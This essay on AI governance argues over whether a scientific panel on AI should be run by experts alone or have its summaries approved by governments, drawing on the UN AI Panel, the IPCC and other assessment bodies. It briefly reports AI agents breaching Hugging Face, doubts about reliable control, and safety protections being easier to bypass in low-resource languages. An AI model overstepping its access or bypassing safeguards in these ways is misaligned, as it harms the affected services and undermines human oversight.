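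Appointing the members was the governments' best opportunity to influence the Panel's findings through its membership, and they won't get another soon because members serve for three years. The zero draft would have let members serve a second term, which might have given them a reason to keep governments happy. The final resolution doesn't mention renewal, so a member can't count on a second term but isn't barred from one.

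The two AI assessments also share some people. Besides Bengio, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany sit on the UN AI Panel and were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. This overlap is unsurprising because both bodies draw on the same field, but it makes their agreement on a finding somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two independent assessments would be.

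### Writing the preliminary report

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. It published its preliminary report on 1 July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes three months of intensive work, with one three-day plenary in person and more than 60 virtual meetings, or nearly five a week. Most members did this work alongside other jobs.

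The members "exercised full discretion" over the content. They have the status of UN experts on mission, and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The report represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point.

The experts evidently used their freedom to include statements that some governments would probably have challenged in a negotiation. The executive summary reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, and it warns that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture".

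The UN AI Panel is independent of governments, but it did not get much review from anyone else either. Its account of its process mentions no round of comments from governments or outside scientists, and refers to "wider consultation with external experts" as a future step. Both the IPCC and the Safety Report send drafts to outside experts and to governments or their nominees. Although 193 governments created the Panel, it seems to have given them less chance to comment than the Safety Report, which Britain commissioned.

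The deadline explains some of this. In the resolution, governments scheduled the first Global Dialogue for July 2026, alongside an ITU summit in Geneva, and required the Panel to present its annual report at the Dialogue. The UN's FAQ therefore promised an "inaugural annual report" for July. The experts delivered a report they called preliminary and committed to updating it.

Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised the result a week later. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that the Panel has not explained how it ranked its topics or how it decides on content when its members disagree. They suspect that frontier AI and catastrophic risk are prominent because some of the Panel's best-known members research them. They can't show this, and they don't question those members'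 integrity, but they argue that without a published method, readers can't tell whether the content reflects considered judgment or merely who was on the Panel. At least one of the critics had supported creating the Panel, since Dignum served on the UN advisory body that proposed it.

The British delegate had asked in February for a published procedure, which is arguably more important for an insulated panel than for the IPCC. Anyone who doubts an IPCC summary can compare the authors' draft with the approved text to see what changed, but no such comparison is possible when experts settle everything among themselves in private meetings.

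### Money, staff and the calendar

Governments have no say over the wording of the Panel's reports, but they fund much of its work. Germany, Japan and Spain gave money or in-kind support for the preliminary report, as did the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation whose wealth comes from the technology industry. The Panel's secretariat acknowledges that the experts couldn't have done their work without these donors. Spain had also helped lead the negotiation that created the Panel.

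Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel names its donors but doesn't disclose the amounts or conditions of their contributions, or publish its members' declarations of interest. They stress that this is not evidence of capture. It would be hard to find a passage in the preliminary report that obviously serves German or Japanese interests. The likelier danger is that a panel that depends on voluntary contributions learns to avoid upsetting the few governments that make them. Outsiders can't judge how large that danger is without knowing how much each government gives.

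The secretariat's position is odder, given what governments wanted. Oweke writes that UN agencies compete for AI mandates as donor money shrinks, and sometimes lobby governments in the negotiations. Member states therefore wanted to limit the UN to administrative and logistical support. They also did not want to give the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and preferred to draw on agencies across the UN. So the second revision of the resolution dropped the references to that office, the ITU and UNESCO, and asked the Secretary-General for "appropriate" support from across the system.

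The office got the job anyway. Its head, Amandeep Gill, coordinates the secretariat, which includes staff from the ITU and UNESCO. The office, the ITU and UNESCO also reviewed the candidates for the Panel. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the secretariat has an "enabling" role and does not direct the scientific work, but it can give "substantive support" on request.

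For the preliminary report, that support included three people from the United Nations University who helped with editing and drafting. According to a note on their role, they answered to the experts on content and language, and to the university only for administrative purposes. The note doesn't cover the nine other staff members, from UNESCO, the ITU, the UN human rights office and other UN bodies, who served as rapporteurs. Tucker and colleagues want a clear firewall between the scientific work and a secretariat based in an office with its own policy mandate. This seems reasonable, because whoever writes up a meeting or drafts a paragraph can shape a report without being instructed to.

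The Panel has more control over its thematic briefs, since it chooses their subjects and needn't wait for a Dialogue. It released the first, on the OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face, as an "advance unedited version" on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* describes another, listed in November, on what countries need to benefit from AI. In it, the experts find that developing frontier models is only one route, and that safety protections are easier to bypass in some languages with little training data. The Panel thus took up one of the main concerns of developing countries, which had pressed for more influence over it but had no formal channel for asking it to do so. Briefs can be published faster than the annual report, but Oweke notes that they get less scientific scrutiny.

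The next annual report is due at the second Global Dialogue, in New York on 3–4 May 2027. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the meeting and must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The fourth revision had called for full negotiations on a declaration, so governments agreed to something weaker here too. They will still bargain over a text about AI in 2027, but it will be their own political document, separate from the Panel's report.

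Those understandings feed into the September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, where the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel's terms of reference continue. Governments could use the review to add the approval step they left out in 2025. They would be deciding about four months after the experts presented their report, when they would still remember any finding that embarrassed them.

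## The case for leaving the text to experts

The best-known early proposal for an expert-run AI panel presented it as a copy of the IPCC. In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman and Schmidt, 2023) called for an International Panel on AI Safety. Mustafa Suleyman had co-founded the AI companies DeepMind and Inflection, and Eric Schmidt had run Google. They wanted computer scientists and researchers to staff and lead the panel, "rather than political appointees or diplomats".

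A week later they set out design principles with five co-authors, including Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) calls for a panel that draws experts from around the world, keeps to safety and security, and has no regulatory powers. It also calls for as little "entanglement with politics" as possible and funding stable enough for "complete analytic independence".

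Suleyman and Schmidt's "IPCC for AI" left out the IPCC's most distinctive procedure, government approval of its summaries, and they did not mention it in either text. They admired the IPCC for setting out what the world does and doesn't know in "authoritative and independent form", which describes its chapters better than its summaries.

Later supporters of insulation have been more explicit about governments. Tucker and his colleagues at Umeå criticise the UN AI Panel because they think independence gives it its value. Without independence, they write, the Panel would be hard to tell apart from the many interest groups already trying to influence AI governance. They call line-by-line approval the IPCC's "sharpest independence problem", worse than its funding. The economist Richard Tol goes further in *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022), arguing that the IPCC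 is too close to policymakers to criticise their mistakes.

### Governments as interested parties

Governments have a stake in what an AI panel finds. They pay for national models and computing centres, buy AI for hospitals, tax offices and armies, and compete over chips and talent. A finding that a type of system is unreliable could embarrass a ministry that has just bought one. If delegates act on such interests, and each delegation can delay agreement on a sentence, the approved text will reflect what governments can tolerate as well as what the evidence shows, and readers would struggle to tell the two apart.

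According to Tucker and colleagues, the US Department of Commerce used an export-control directive in June 2026 to make Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide, then reversed the order 18 days later. The US would therefore have a direct interest in whether a panel found that such emergency suspensions work, and it would also have a say over the panel's text. The EU and China, which have binding rules on AI, would have similar reasons to dispute a finding that existing rules are inadequate.

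Tol observes that officials will grudgingly accept a warning that their plans are too weak, because plans are always changing. They are much less willing to announce that a past policy failed, made things worse or was corrupt. This reluctance matters increasingly for AI, because the first laws and export controls are now old enough to evaluate.

He also thinks that governments influence the IPCC well before the approval session. The scenarios in its reports assume that poor countries catch up with rich ones and that no wars break out. Tol attributes this to the panel's majority of developing countries, whose governments might seem to be admitting failure if they accepted a projection of economic stagnation. He is guessing at motives, and modellers have their own reasons to keep scenarios simple. But if he is right, removing the approval session would not remove all government pressure.

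If governments must approve the summary by consensus, the United States could object to one finding and China to another, and the summary might lose both. Rival interests might cancel out if governments voted on each sentence instead.

### Room for pressure in uncertain forecasts

The IPCC's rule that a summary can't contradict the underlying chapters protects a finding only as far as the evidence settles it. If a chapter supports either "likely" or "plausible", the scientists have little ground for refusing a government that wants the weaker word.

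Many important statements about AI risk are of this kind. Analysts can check a model of flood risk against records of past floods, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 specialists, points out that the catastrophes AI risk models are meant to anticipate haven't happened. Results from existing tests of AI models are hard to convert into estimates of real-world risk, so analysts ask experts for probabilities. A small change in assumptions can then change the result a great deal.

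An AI panel can't simply wait for better data. The UN AI Panel warned in the press release for its preliminary report that policymakers who wait for clear evidence may miss their chance to act (quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). A panel that accepts this will often have to report judgments before the evidence is clear, and a determined delegate could challenge them.

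Some AI forecasts are more robust than others, though. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the growth rate changed by less than 10% under every variation tested. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human task times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A delegate could fairly ask for a caveat on a particular horizon but would have a weaker case against the trend. Political pressure is probably most effective on subjects such as loss of control, where nobody can run a check like this.

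But the experts have the same freedom. If the evidence allows two wordings, they can choose the one that suits their leanings as easily as a ministry can choose the one that suits its interests. So this argument shows that government approval adds a source of bias to uncertain findings, but not that experts alone would be unbiased.

### Responsibility for the text

When a few named people control every word of a report, they have a reason to be careful because readers know whom to blame for a mistake. A negotiated summary weakens that incentive because its authors can blame a bad sentence on the delegates, as Trenberth did after Madrid. A government can also approve the text while denying that it endorses the findings, as the United States did with the report on 1.5°C.

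The argument fits the International AI Safety Report better than it fits the UN AI Panel. Bengio makes the final decision on the Safety Report, so he can't claim that a government such as Saudi Arabia's made him write something. Forty people wrote the UN panel's preliminary report, and none of them has to endorse every point, so a critic who finds an error can't tell which members endorse it.

This accountability is also limited. The main penalty for a bad assessment is a loss of reputation among other scientists, which does little to prevent an error that most of the field shares.

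### How fast the findings go out of date

Defenders of insulated panels often argue that negotiation is too slow for AI, and Suleyman and Schmidt wanted assessments to be timely. The IPCC publishes its assessments every five to seven years (The Brussels Times, *UN fails to agree on climate science report*, 2026). The biodiversity panel IPBES takes about three years per assessment, according to Oweke. Both AI bodies aim to report annually.

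METR's latest figures show how much can change in that time. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that time horizons, measured largely on software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow as follows:

| Period | Length | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| A typical IPCC approval session | 1 week | about 5% |
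| The minimum comment period on a second IPCC draft | 8 weeks | about 40% |
| The gap between two annual AI reports | 1 year | 10 times |
| An IPBES assessment | 3 years | about 1,000 times |
| The shortest IPCC cycle | 5 years | about 100,000 times |

The bottom rows are calculations, not forecasts, because the trend may not continue at this pace for years. It has also sped up recently. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, or 4.3 months. The UN AI Panel included an estimate of the doubling time in its July report, and METR published a newer one before the end of November.

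An IPCC-length cycle would be useless for describing what AI agents can do, whoever approved the text. Even an annual report would be out by a factor of ten on METR's measure by the time its successor appeared. The approval session itself adds very little delay. Many findings also age more slowly than METR's. If safety protections are easier to bypass in languages with little training data, for example, that will probably still be worth knowing a year later.

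The table is based on the assumption that governments finish on time. Two recent disputes, over the IPCC's next assessment and the UN's main environmental report, show what can happen when they don't agree.

### The dispute over the IPCC's timetable

The IPCC began its seventh assessment in July 2023, and governments still haven't agreed when to publish its three main reports. A *Q&A* on the standoff by the climate news site Carbon Brief shows that governments settled the timetable of every earlier cycle within two years, and of the first within seven months. This time they have failed to agree at six meetings in a row, in Istanbul, Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima, Bangkok and Addis Ababa.

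Governments disagree about whether all three reports should come out before the second "global stocktake" ends in November 2028. They use this five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement to guide their next climate targets. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among those pushing hardest for later dates for the reports on climate impacts and on cutting emissions. China and South Africa also opposed the faster schedule in Sofia in 2024, according to Climate Home News.

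These countries argue that developing countries' authors and governments have fewer resources and need longer to prepare, review and approve the reports. Scientists in poorer countries also take longer to publish their research, so an early cut-off date would exclude more of their work. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, calls the faster schedule unprecedented. The IPCC selected the authors only in August 2025, which would leave less than three years before the stocktake's technical phase ends.

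Dozens of countries disagree. The Netherlands said that reports published after the stocktake would be much less relevant to policy, and France complained of attempts to slow the schedule "arbitrarily". Saint Kitts and Nevis, a small island state with few officials, said the plan was "neither compressed nor rushed". De Pryck told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but she thought some comments about inclusion were legitimate. She is probably right on both points, and delegations that want to stall have good reason to raise legitimate concerns.

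At an IPCC meeting in Addis Ababa from 12 to 16 October 2026, a contact group narrowed seven possible timetables to four. The report on cutting emissions would appear in September 2028 under the quickest and in July 2029 under the slowest. Governments couldn't resolve this ten-month difference or agree on a budget. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, suspended the meeting on the Friday evening and called the outcome a "profound disappointment", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

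Delegates met again online in December and agreed on a budget for 2027, but they put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, as Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports. Skea had warned that publishing everything before the stocktake would require a decision by the end of 2026, so the countries that wanted a delay may already have got one. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, told *Le Figaro* that the IPCC could continue its work only "under very difficult conditions".

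This dispute is good evidence against letting a consensus of governments control a panel's calendar and budget. It is weaker evidence against approval, because nobody in the dispute was negotiating a finding. As recently as April, Skea said that the science itself "has not been held up". Approval contributes to the dispute indirectly, since one argument for later dates is that small delegations need time to prepare for approval sessions.

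The UN AI Panel is partly protected from such a dispute. Its founding resolution requires an annual report, so one country can't postpone the report by objecting to a date. The panel's budget has no such protection because it depends on voluntary contributions.

### A summary that governments couldn't agree on

The *Global Environment Outlook* is a better test because governments disagreed about its text. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes this assessment about every five years. Since 1997 it had always come with a summary for policymakers that governments negotiated line by line.

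In late October 2025, delegates spent five days in Nairobi trying to approve the summary of the seventh edition of the UN's Global Environment Outlook, and failed for the first time. The news agency AFP, which saw the minutes, reported in *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report*, carried by eNCA, that Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels. Other countries objected to wording on gender, conflict and environmentally harmful subsidies. UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, recalled that the US delegation stayed quiet until the very end, when it stated its opposition, while participants quoted by SDG News thought the Trump administration had played a decisive role. These accounts are compatible because, under consensus, a delegation can block the text even if it speaks only once, at the end.

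The failure doesn't seem to have delayed the report. UNEP's *An Ambitious Roadmap to a Green and Prosperous Future* lists the approval meeting for October and the launch for December, and UNEP released all 1,200-odd pages in December. It also issued the *Global Environment Outlook 7 Executive Summary* (2025), so readers still had a short version.

UNEP lost the governments' agreement. At the UN Environment Assembly that month, delegates couldn't settle how to reflect the report in their decisions. According to IISD, they in the end did not mention it in their decision on UNEP's medium-term strategy. Defenders of insulation can fairly say that experts would have finished the summary. But the same delegates could still have ignored it in the Assembly, so insulation would have prevented only part of the damage.

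### How much delay comes from approval

Assessments are very slow, and abolishing the government approval session would make them only slightly faster, because writing and review take up most of the time. More than 300 experts worked on the *Global Environment Outlook* for about three years. UNEP set aside August to October 2025, less than a tenth of that time, for governments to review and approve the summary. In the IPCC's current cycle, authors would have about 32 months between their selection and April 2028, the earliest date proposed for a main report. An approval session lasts a week or two.

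The argument from speed is much stronger for the AI bodies, which report annually, than for the IPCC, the usual comparison. The UN AI Panel wrote its preliminary report in three months, and a review on UNEP's schedule would have roughly doubled that time. For a thematic brief, such as the one on the Hugging Face breach that summer, a round of government comments and an approval meeting could easily take longer than the writing.

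However, the Panel was fast partly because it skipped outside review, which is separate from government approval. The Safety Report takes outside comments, and new editions still came out in January 2025 and February 2026. An annual AI assessment evidently has time for a round of government comments. Fitting in a negotiation would be much harder, because it may overrun or end, as in Nairobi, with no agreed text.

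### Who else can influence the experts

The main objection to insulating the panel from governments is that other groups also have an interest in its findings. Those groups would still be involved, but no government delegation would be there to question them.

AI companies employ some of the experts. Oweke counts four UN AI Panel members whose main jobs are at large US technology firms, a tenth of the Panel. He adds that some of those firms have faced accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. Four people can't outvote the other 36, but a panel that works by broad consensus may soften a sentence to win the agreement of four respected colleagues. Excluding company scientists would also deprive the Panel of expertise, since a lot of frontier research happens inside the companies. Industry also pays for much AI research, and Oweke thinks this steers the field towards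 commercial uses and away from studying AI's effects on society.

Ties to donors raise a similar worry. Tucker and colleagues find it awkward that a panel that warns about the concentration of AI power relies on three high-income governments and a private fund built on technology wealth. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, an investigation published by the news site Byline Times in September 2026, Ahmed reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems it assesses. Such ties are common in a small field, and they don't show that anyone changed a finding.

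A dominant chair can be another source of bias. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) examines how Bengio's roles overlap. British officials announced in April 2025 that they planned to give Mila, the research institute he founded, a contract worth £720,000 without inviting other bids. The first reason officials listed was Mila's special tie to Bengio as chair of the Safety Report. Bengio also joined the advisory board of a British research-funding programme, and he leads a project it funds. Kahl accepts that each role may be properly governed, but objects that nobody has shown who checks how the roles fit together. The contract also shows that a chair's institute can take money from a government even when the panel keeps governments away from its text.

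The experts rely heavily on evidence from the companies they assess. Tucker and colleagues note that the UN AI Panel warned about developers testing their own systems, but then based many of its claims about AI capabilities on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or organisations close to them. The 2023 proposal by Suleyman and colleagues would have made this dependence part of the panel's design, because it wanted the panel to protect companies' intellectual property so that they would feel comfortable sharing detailed information. A panel that needs companies to keep sharing information may hesitate to offend them.

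Experts also have a stake in their own earlier work. Tol complains that many of the researchers who build climate scenarios hold key positions in the IPCC, and that they were slow to concede errors when two statisticians challenged their economics. Some of the UN AI Panel's members likewise helped develop the methods and threat models it now evaluates.

### Why approval wouldn't remove these influences

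Defenders of insulation can concede all of this and still reject approval as the remedy. Delegates reading a draft sentence in an approval session don't see who pays its author or which test results a company held back. Approval can even give companies another way to influence the text, as in Madrid, where an industry group's representative passed notes to Saudi delegates. The IPCC handles conflicts of interest separately from line-by-line approval, by having its authors declare their interests in confidence to a standing committee.

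Tucker and colleagues propose remedies that directly target the influences they describe. Each Panel member would publish their interests, as experts at the European Medicines Agency do in a searchable database. A standing committee would decide when a member must withdraw from a topic, and the Panel would consider the balance of its writing teams. Donors would pay into a common fund, so that no government's money is tied to a particular report. The Panel would also publish its deliberations and state how confident it is in each finding.

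Some of these remedies would work better than others. Pooled funding is straightforward and would make it harder for one donor to threaten a report. Publishing members' interests would let readers judge those interests, although it wouldn't change what the members think. Rules on withdrawal could be awkward in a field this small, because if everyone with industry money had to step aside from a chapter on frontier models, the Panel might lose most of the people who understand them.

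The Panel's dependence on developers' data is the hardest problem to fix with rules about its members. Independent testing would help, and so would open data like the data that let ErnestScribbler rework METR's estimates, though even he had to ask METR for more to test one possible bias. Governments may be able to help by running their own tests or requiring companies to share results, neither of which would require changing the Panel's text.

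The Panel could adopt some of the proposed safeguards now, including rules on how it reaches conclusions and records disagreement. But Tucker and colleagues assign member states and the UN the tasks of managing interests and funding and separating the Panel from the UN secretariat. The experts therefore need governments' help to become more independent, and some of the governments that would have to pay into a common fund might prefer a panel they can influence.

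## The case for government approval

Supporters of government approval worry most that officials will distrust a panel's findings or feel free to ignore them once a report comes out. The panel could then achieve little even if it is right. In Oweke's view, governments treat a panel as legitimate when it responds to their priorities and pays attention to the political context of their decisions.

The fullest argument for an IPCC-style report on AI appeared in August 2024, when the UN was still deciding what kind of panel to create. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) recommended that scientists and member states write a broad UN report together, and that independent scientists write a separate one. The paper grew out of a workshop, and its 24 authors don't all agree with every point.

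They reasoned that the UN's advantage over specialist bodies is its ability to bring the world's governments together. A UN report written by scientists alone would give up that advantage and would probably still lack the technical depth of a report from a specialist body. They also feared that such a report would dilute the material on AI risk.

The UN went on to create roughly the kind of body they had advised against. Its 40 experts cover seven domains, and governments don't help write the text. The dilution they predicted hasn't happened so far, judging by the Umeå critics' complaint that frontier AI and catastrophic risk were prominent in the preliminary report. They also predicted that the UN would lose the political benefits of writing a report with governments, which is harder to check.

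### Why agreeing to a sentence might matter

Hughes, in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, explains how reviewing and approving a report can commit a government to it. She wrote the paper for people designing a panel on antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them. Before a ministry comments on an IPCC draft, officials must read it and, ideally, consult other departments and settle on a national position. Delegates then defend that position in the approval session. By the end, several officials know the evidence, and their government has agreed to the report's account of it.

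If governments had approved the UN AI Panel's finding that stopping the Hugging Face breach was no assurance of reliable control, a government that later called existing controls adequate would have to explain why it had accepted the finding. Without that approval, it can reply that the finding came from 40 people over whom it has no authority.

Pouget and colleagues see a further benefit in the negotiation itself. The people who take part also work on AI in other international forums and in their own countries' policymaking, where they can use the knowledge and contacts they gained from a week of arguing over a summary.

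However, a participant in one of Hughes's roundtables thought that reviewing and commenting on the draft already creates "ownership" of the result. If so, the case for approval is weaker, because a panel could get some of the same benefit from a round of government comments without letting any government block a sentence. Approval would still add a public commitment.

It also matters which officials take part. Most of the IPCC's national contact points work in environment departments, climate departments or weather services, and Hughes thinks their authority within government affects how well a country uses the reports. A weather service's approval doesn't, in practice, commit the finance ministry. An AI panel would have the same problem if digital ministries approved its findings while trade or defence ministries made the important decisions.

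### What delegates learn, and what they ask

Negotiating a text can also teach delegates the science. In Madrid, the Kenyan delegate who had wanted to drop a chapter spent much of a day questioning its authors and then defended it. This learning matters most for governments with few experts of their own. Hughes notes that many developed countries carry out national climate assessments, while many developing countries rely on the IPCC's.

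Delegates need at least as much teaching about AI. The co-chairs of the UN AI Panel briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, shortly before they published the preliminary report. According to the transcript of the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Romania's delegate said that the Panel was readier than the member states to look at AI from different angles, and that many of those states didn't understand what AI was about. The co-chairs answered questions, but the delegates had no draft to read and no decision to make. An approval session would have given them a stronger reason to study the findings.

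Their questions could also improve the text, because experts who have spent months on a draft easily stop noticing what it leaves unexplained. At the report's launch on 1 July, Bengio told journalists that technical progress had been doubling every few months "according to some metrics" (UN transcript). A delegate might reasonably ask what is doubling, and whether a health minister can learn anything from it about the software that hospitals are buying. His co-chair, Maria Ressa, said that top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be too hard for AI, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Someone who doesn't follow AI benchmarks would want to know what a system that scores 45% can do at work.

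This fits De Pryck's judgment that most delegates' comments make IPCC summaries clearer, and Houghton's view that the text negotiated in Madrid was better than the draft. But delegates can ask what a sentence means without having the power to block it. Clarity is therefore a reason for authors and officials to discuss the text together, but a much weaker reason to give officials final approval.

### A voice for countries without frontier AI

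Line-by-line approval gives every member the same formal power, so a small island state can object to a sentence just as the United States can, whatever either spends on research. That matters because frontier AI developers are "basically concentrated in two countries", as Estonia's ambassador Rein Tammsaar told UN News. Tammsaar, who co-chaired the July dialogue in Geneva, said that developing countries feared falling too far behind to catch up, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026).

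The IPCC's founders had a similar problem. When developing countries were reluctant to accept the first report, the panel's chairman, Bert Bolin, said that many of them "simply do not trust" assessments in which their scientists and policymakers had not taken part. Hughes quotes him asking whether global credibility didn't demand global representation. Developing countries had objected to treating climate change as a purely technical matter and wanted the IPCC to assess it as a question of development.

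Governments' priorities on AI also differ from those of other groups. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva dialogue. IT-Online reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. A summary that governments had to approve would probably devote more space to computing power, skills and access. Supporters would say this makes the summary more useful to its main readers. People mostly worried about dangerous AI would see this emphasis as the dilution that Pouget and colleagues feared from a scientist-led report.

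At the June briefing, diplomats from developing countries pressed for more attention to these subjects. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, the Group of 77 and China, asked whether the Panel would make concrete recommendations on access to technology, financing and technology transfer. India wanted the benefits of AI for developing countries to get as much attention as its risks. Its delegate told the UN meeting that keeping to the mandate that governments had negotiated was essential to "broad ownership of the Panel's work".

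Neither statement amounts to a demand for line-by-line approval. India also said that the Panel should remain a source of impartial expertise and avoid becoming "a forum for political negotiation". In 2025 the developing countries had asked for much less than approval. Approval wouldn't have met the Group of 77's request for recommendations unless governments had also dropped the rule against prescription. Bengio answered that recommending policies would quickly politicise the Panel.

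Equal formal rights don't give governments equal influence. About 120 of the IPCC's 195 member governments attend a plenary, and only around 40 take an active part in decisions and approvals, according to research that Hughes summarises. The IPCC pays for some delegates from poorer countries to travel, but some of them have had to leave when approval sessions overran. The secretariat now offers information sessions before approval sessions. If an AI panel copied the approval session without paying for preparation and longer stays, the poorer countries it was meant to help might gain little.

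Still, approval gives those countries a power that an insulated panel can't, because a delegate who attends, understands the draft and sees a serious problem can hold up the text until somebody deals with it. The United States and China would have the same power, and larger delegations to use it.

### Choices that evidence can't settle

Some disputes over a summary are about matters of judgment, such as which findings to put first, how to group countries, and which harms are serious enough to include. Expertise in machine learning gives a scientist no special authority over these choices, but governments have at least some claim to make them on behalf of their populations.

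Salvaggio (2026), for example, argues in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that when the UN AI Panel's experts adapted definitions of AI from the OECD and the EU's AI Act, they obscured the role of designers and developers. He thinks that in trying to be neutral, the Panel did "precisely what its mandate aimed to avoid: politics". He also points out that the definition fits poorly with the Panel's own report, in which it attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. If lawmakers borrow the Panel's wording, it could affect whom they hold responsible when a system causes harm.

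Delegates might not have chosen a better definition, since a country with large AI companies might prefer one that leaves developers out. But if governments had negotiated the definition, it would have been clear that the definition was political, and a country that wanted to mention developers could have argued for it before publication.

A panel also has to decide how prominently to report a severe but poorly understood danger. Bengio told the General Assembly that governments that can't wait for strong evidence may guard against risks that never materialise, or ignore risks that do. To make its decision, the panel has to take some view of which mistake would be worse. Scientists can estimate how likely the danger is and how much harm it could do, but people who agree on both may still want different levels of caution.

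This argument supports involving governments only where values are at stake. Line-by-line approval goes much further, because it lets delegates object to a measured failure rate as well as help choose a definition. Governments also don't always represent their people's values, and a delegate from a dictatorship has little more of a popular mandate than a professor does.

### Does approval win acceptance?

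The IPCC is the best evidence that approved findings can shape international law. Its first report, in 1990, gave governments a shared basis for negotiating the UN climate convention, concluded in 1992. According to Hughes, IPCC reports also identified carbon dioxide and methane as gases that needed collective targets. The global stocktake under the Paris Agreement now uses the reports as the "best available science" for judging countries' progress. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) also ties the IPCC's reports closely to the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement.

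Negotiators also shaped what the scientists assessed. They produced the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and Hughes describes how IPCC scientists then had to assess it, which helped make it legitimate. Governments that request an assessment because they need it for a treaty are likely to use it whether or not they have approved each line. Governments had approved IPCC summaries since 1990, but approval alone did not give the reports a formal role in judging collective progress, which they gained only with the Paris Agreement.

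Approval also doesn't stop a government from distancing itself from the findings, as the United States did with its recorded statement on the 1.5°C report. A determined government can negotiate, win changes to the text, and still reject the result. The US may have lost some credibility with other delegations by making the statement.

The biodiversity panel IPBES also fits the theory poorly. Governments help to set the scope of its assessments and approve its summaries, usually in less detail than at the IPCC. Yet Pouget and colleagues report that a 2019 review suggested it needed to do more to engage important stakeholders and feed into policy. They concede that efforts modelled on the IPCC haven't gained the same traction, and that an IPCC for AI may be too ambitious.

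So approval does not guarantee acceptance, but it does make open rejection somewhat more awkward and give friendly governments an agreed text to quote to reluctant ones. That could help in a close negotiation, but it would do little to move a government that had already decided to leave the process.

### Influence without line-by-line approval

Some expert bodies have influenced governments without negotiating each sentence of their reports with them. Under Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the parties must review their controls at least every four years based on scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. The parties convene panels of experts and set their terms of reference, and the panels report back. Governments then negotiate over the controls, which they have tightened several times, but they don't approve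 the panels' reports line by line.

The treaty gave those findings an obvious use. Governments had already agreed to restrict a defined group of chemicals, so an expert who reported that a substitute worked was helping them carry out that decision. Scientists could also measure atmospheric ozone to check whether the controls were having an effect. Relatively few companies made the chemicals, and those companies could sell substitutes.

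AI shares only part of this. A few companies do build the most advanced models, but no treaty obliges governments to revise limits on those models when a panel reports. The UN AI Panel covers subjects from labour markets to child safety, and no single measurement is as central to its work as ozone is to the Montreal panels' work. A company that gives up a dangerous capability may have no substitute to sell. The Montreal panels show that experts can do without government approval when governments have already committed to act on their reports, but governments have made no such commitment on AI.

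The UN's committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, is closer in form to the UN AI Panel. The General Assembly appoints UNSCEAR's scientists, and the committee reports directly to the Assembly. Governments supply data, commission reports and review drafts, but they don't approve the reports. The Assembly then passes resolutions acknowledging the reports, which Pouget and colleagues say reinforces their legitimacy. So governments can give a report political weight after the scientists have finished it.

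Pouget and colleagues nevertheless think that the UNSCEAR model would suit AI less well. Radiation science is fairly stable. The committee avoids safety standards and the economic benefits of nuclear technology, and its scientists come from only 31 countries. AI changes quickly, is closely tied to trade and security, and concerns every government.

These are real differences, but most of them count against approval as well. A fast-moving field leaves little time for negotiation, and economic rivalry gives delegates more reasons to obstruct it. Getting 193 governments to agree on sentences about AI would be much harder than getting 31 to agree on radiation doses. Without UNSCEAR's advantages, an insulated panel on AI will have a difficult time, but an approved report would not necessarily have an easier one.

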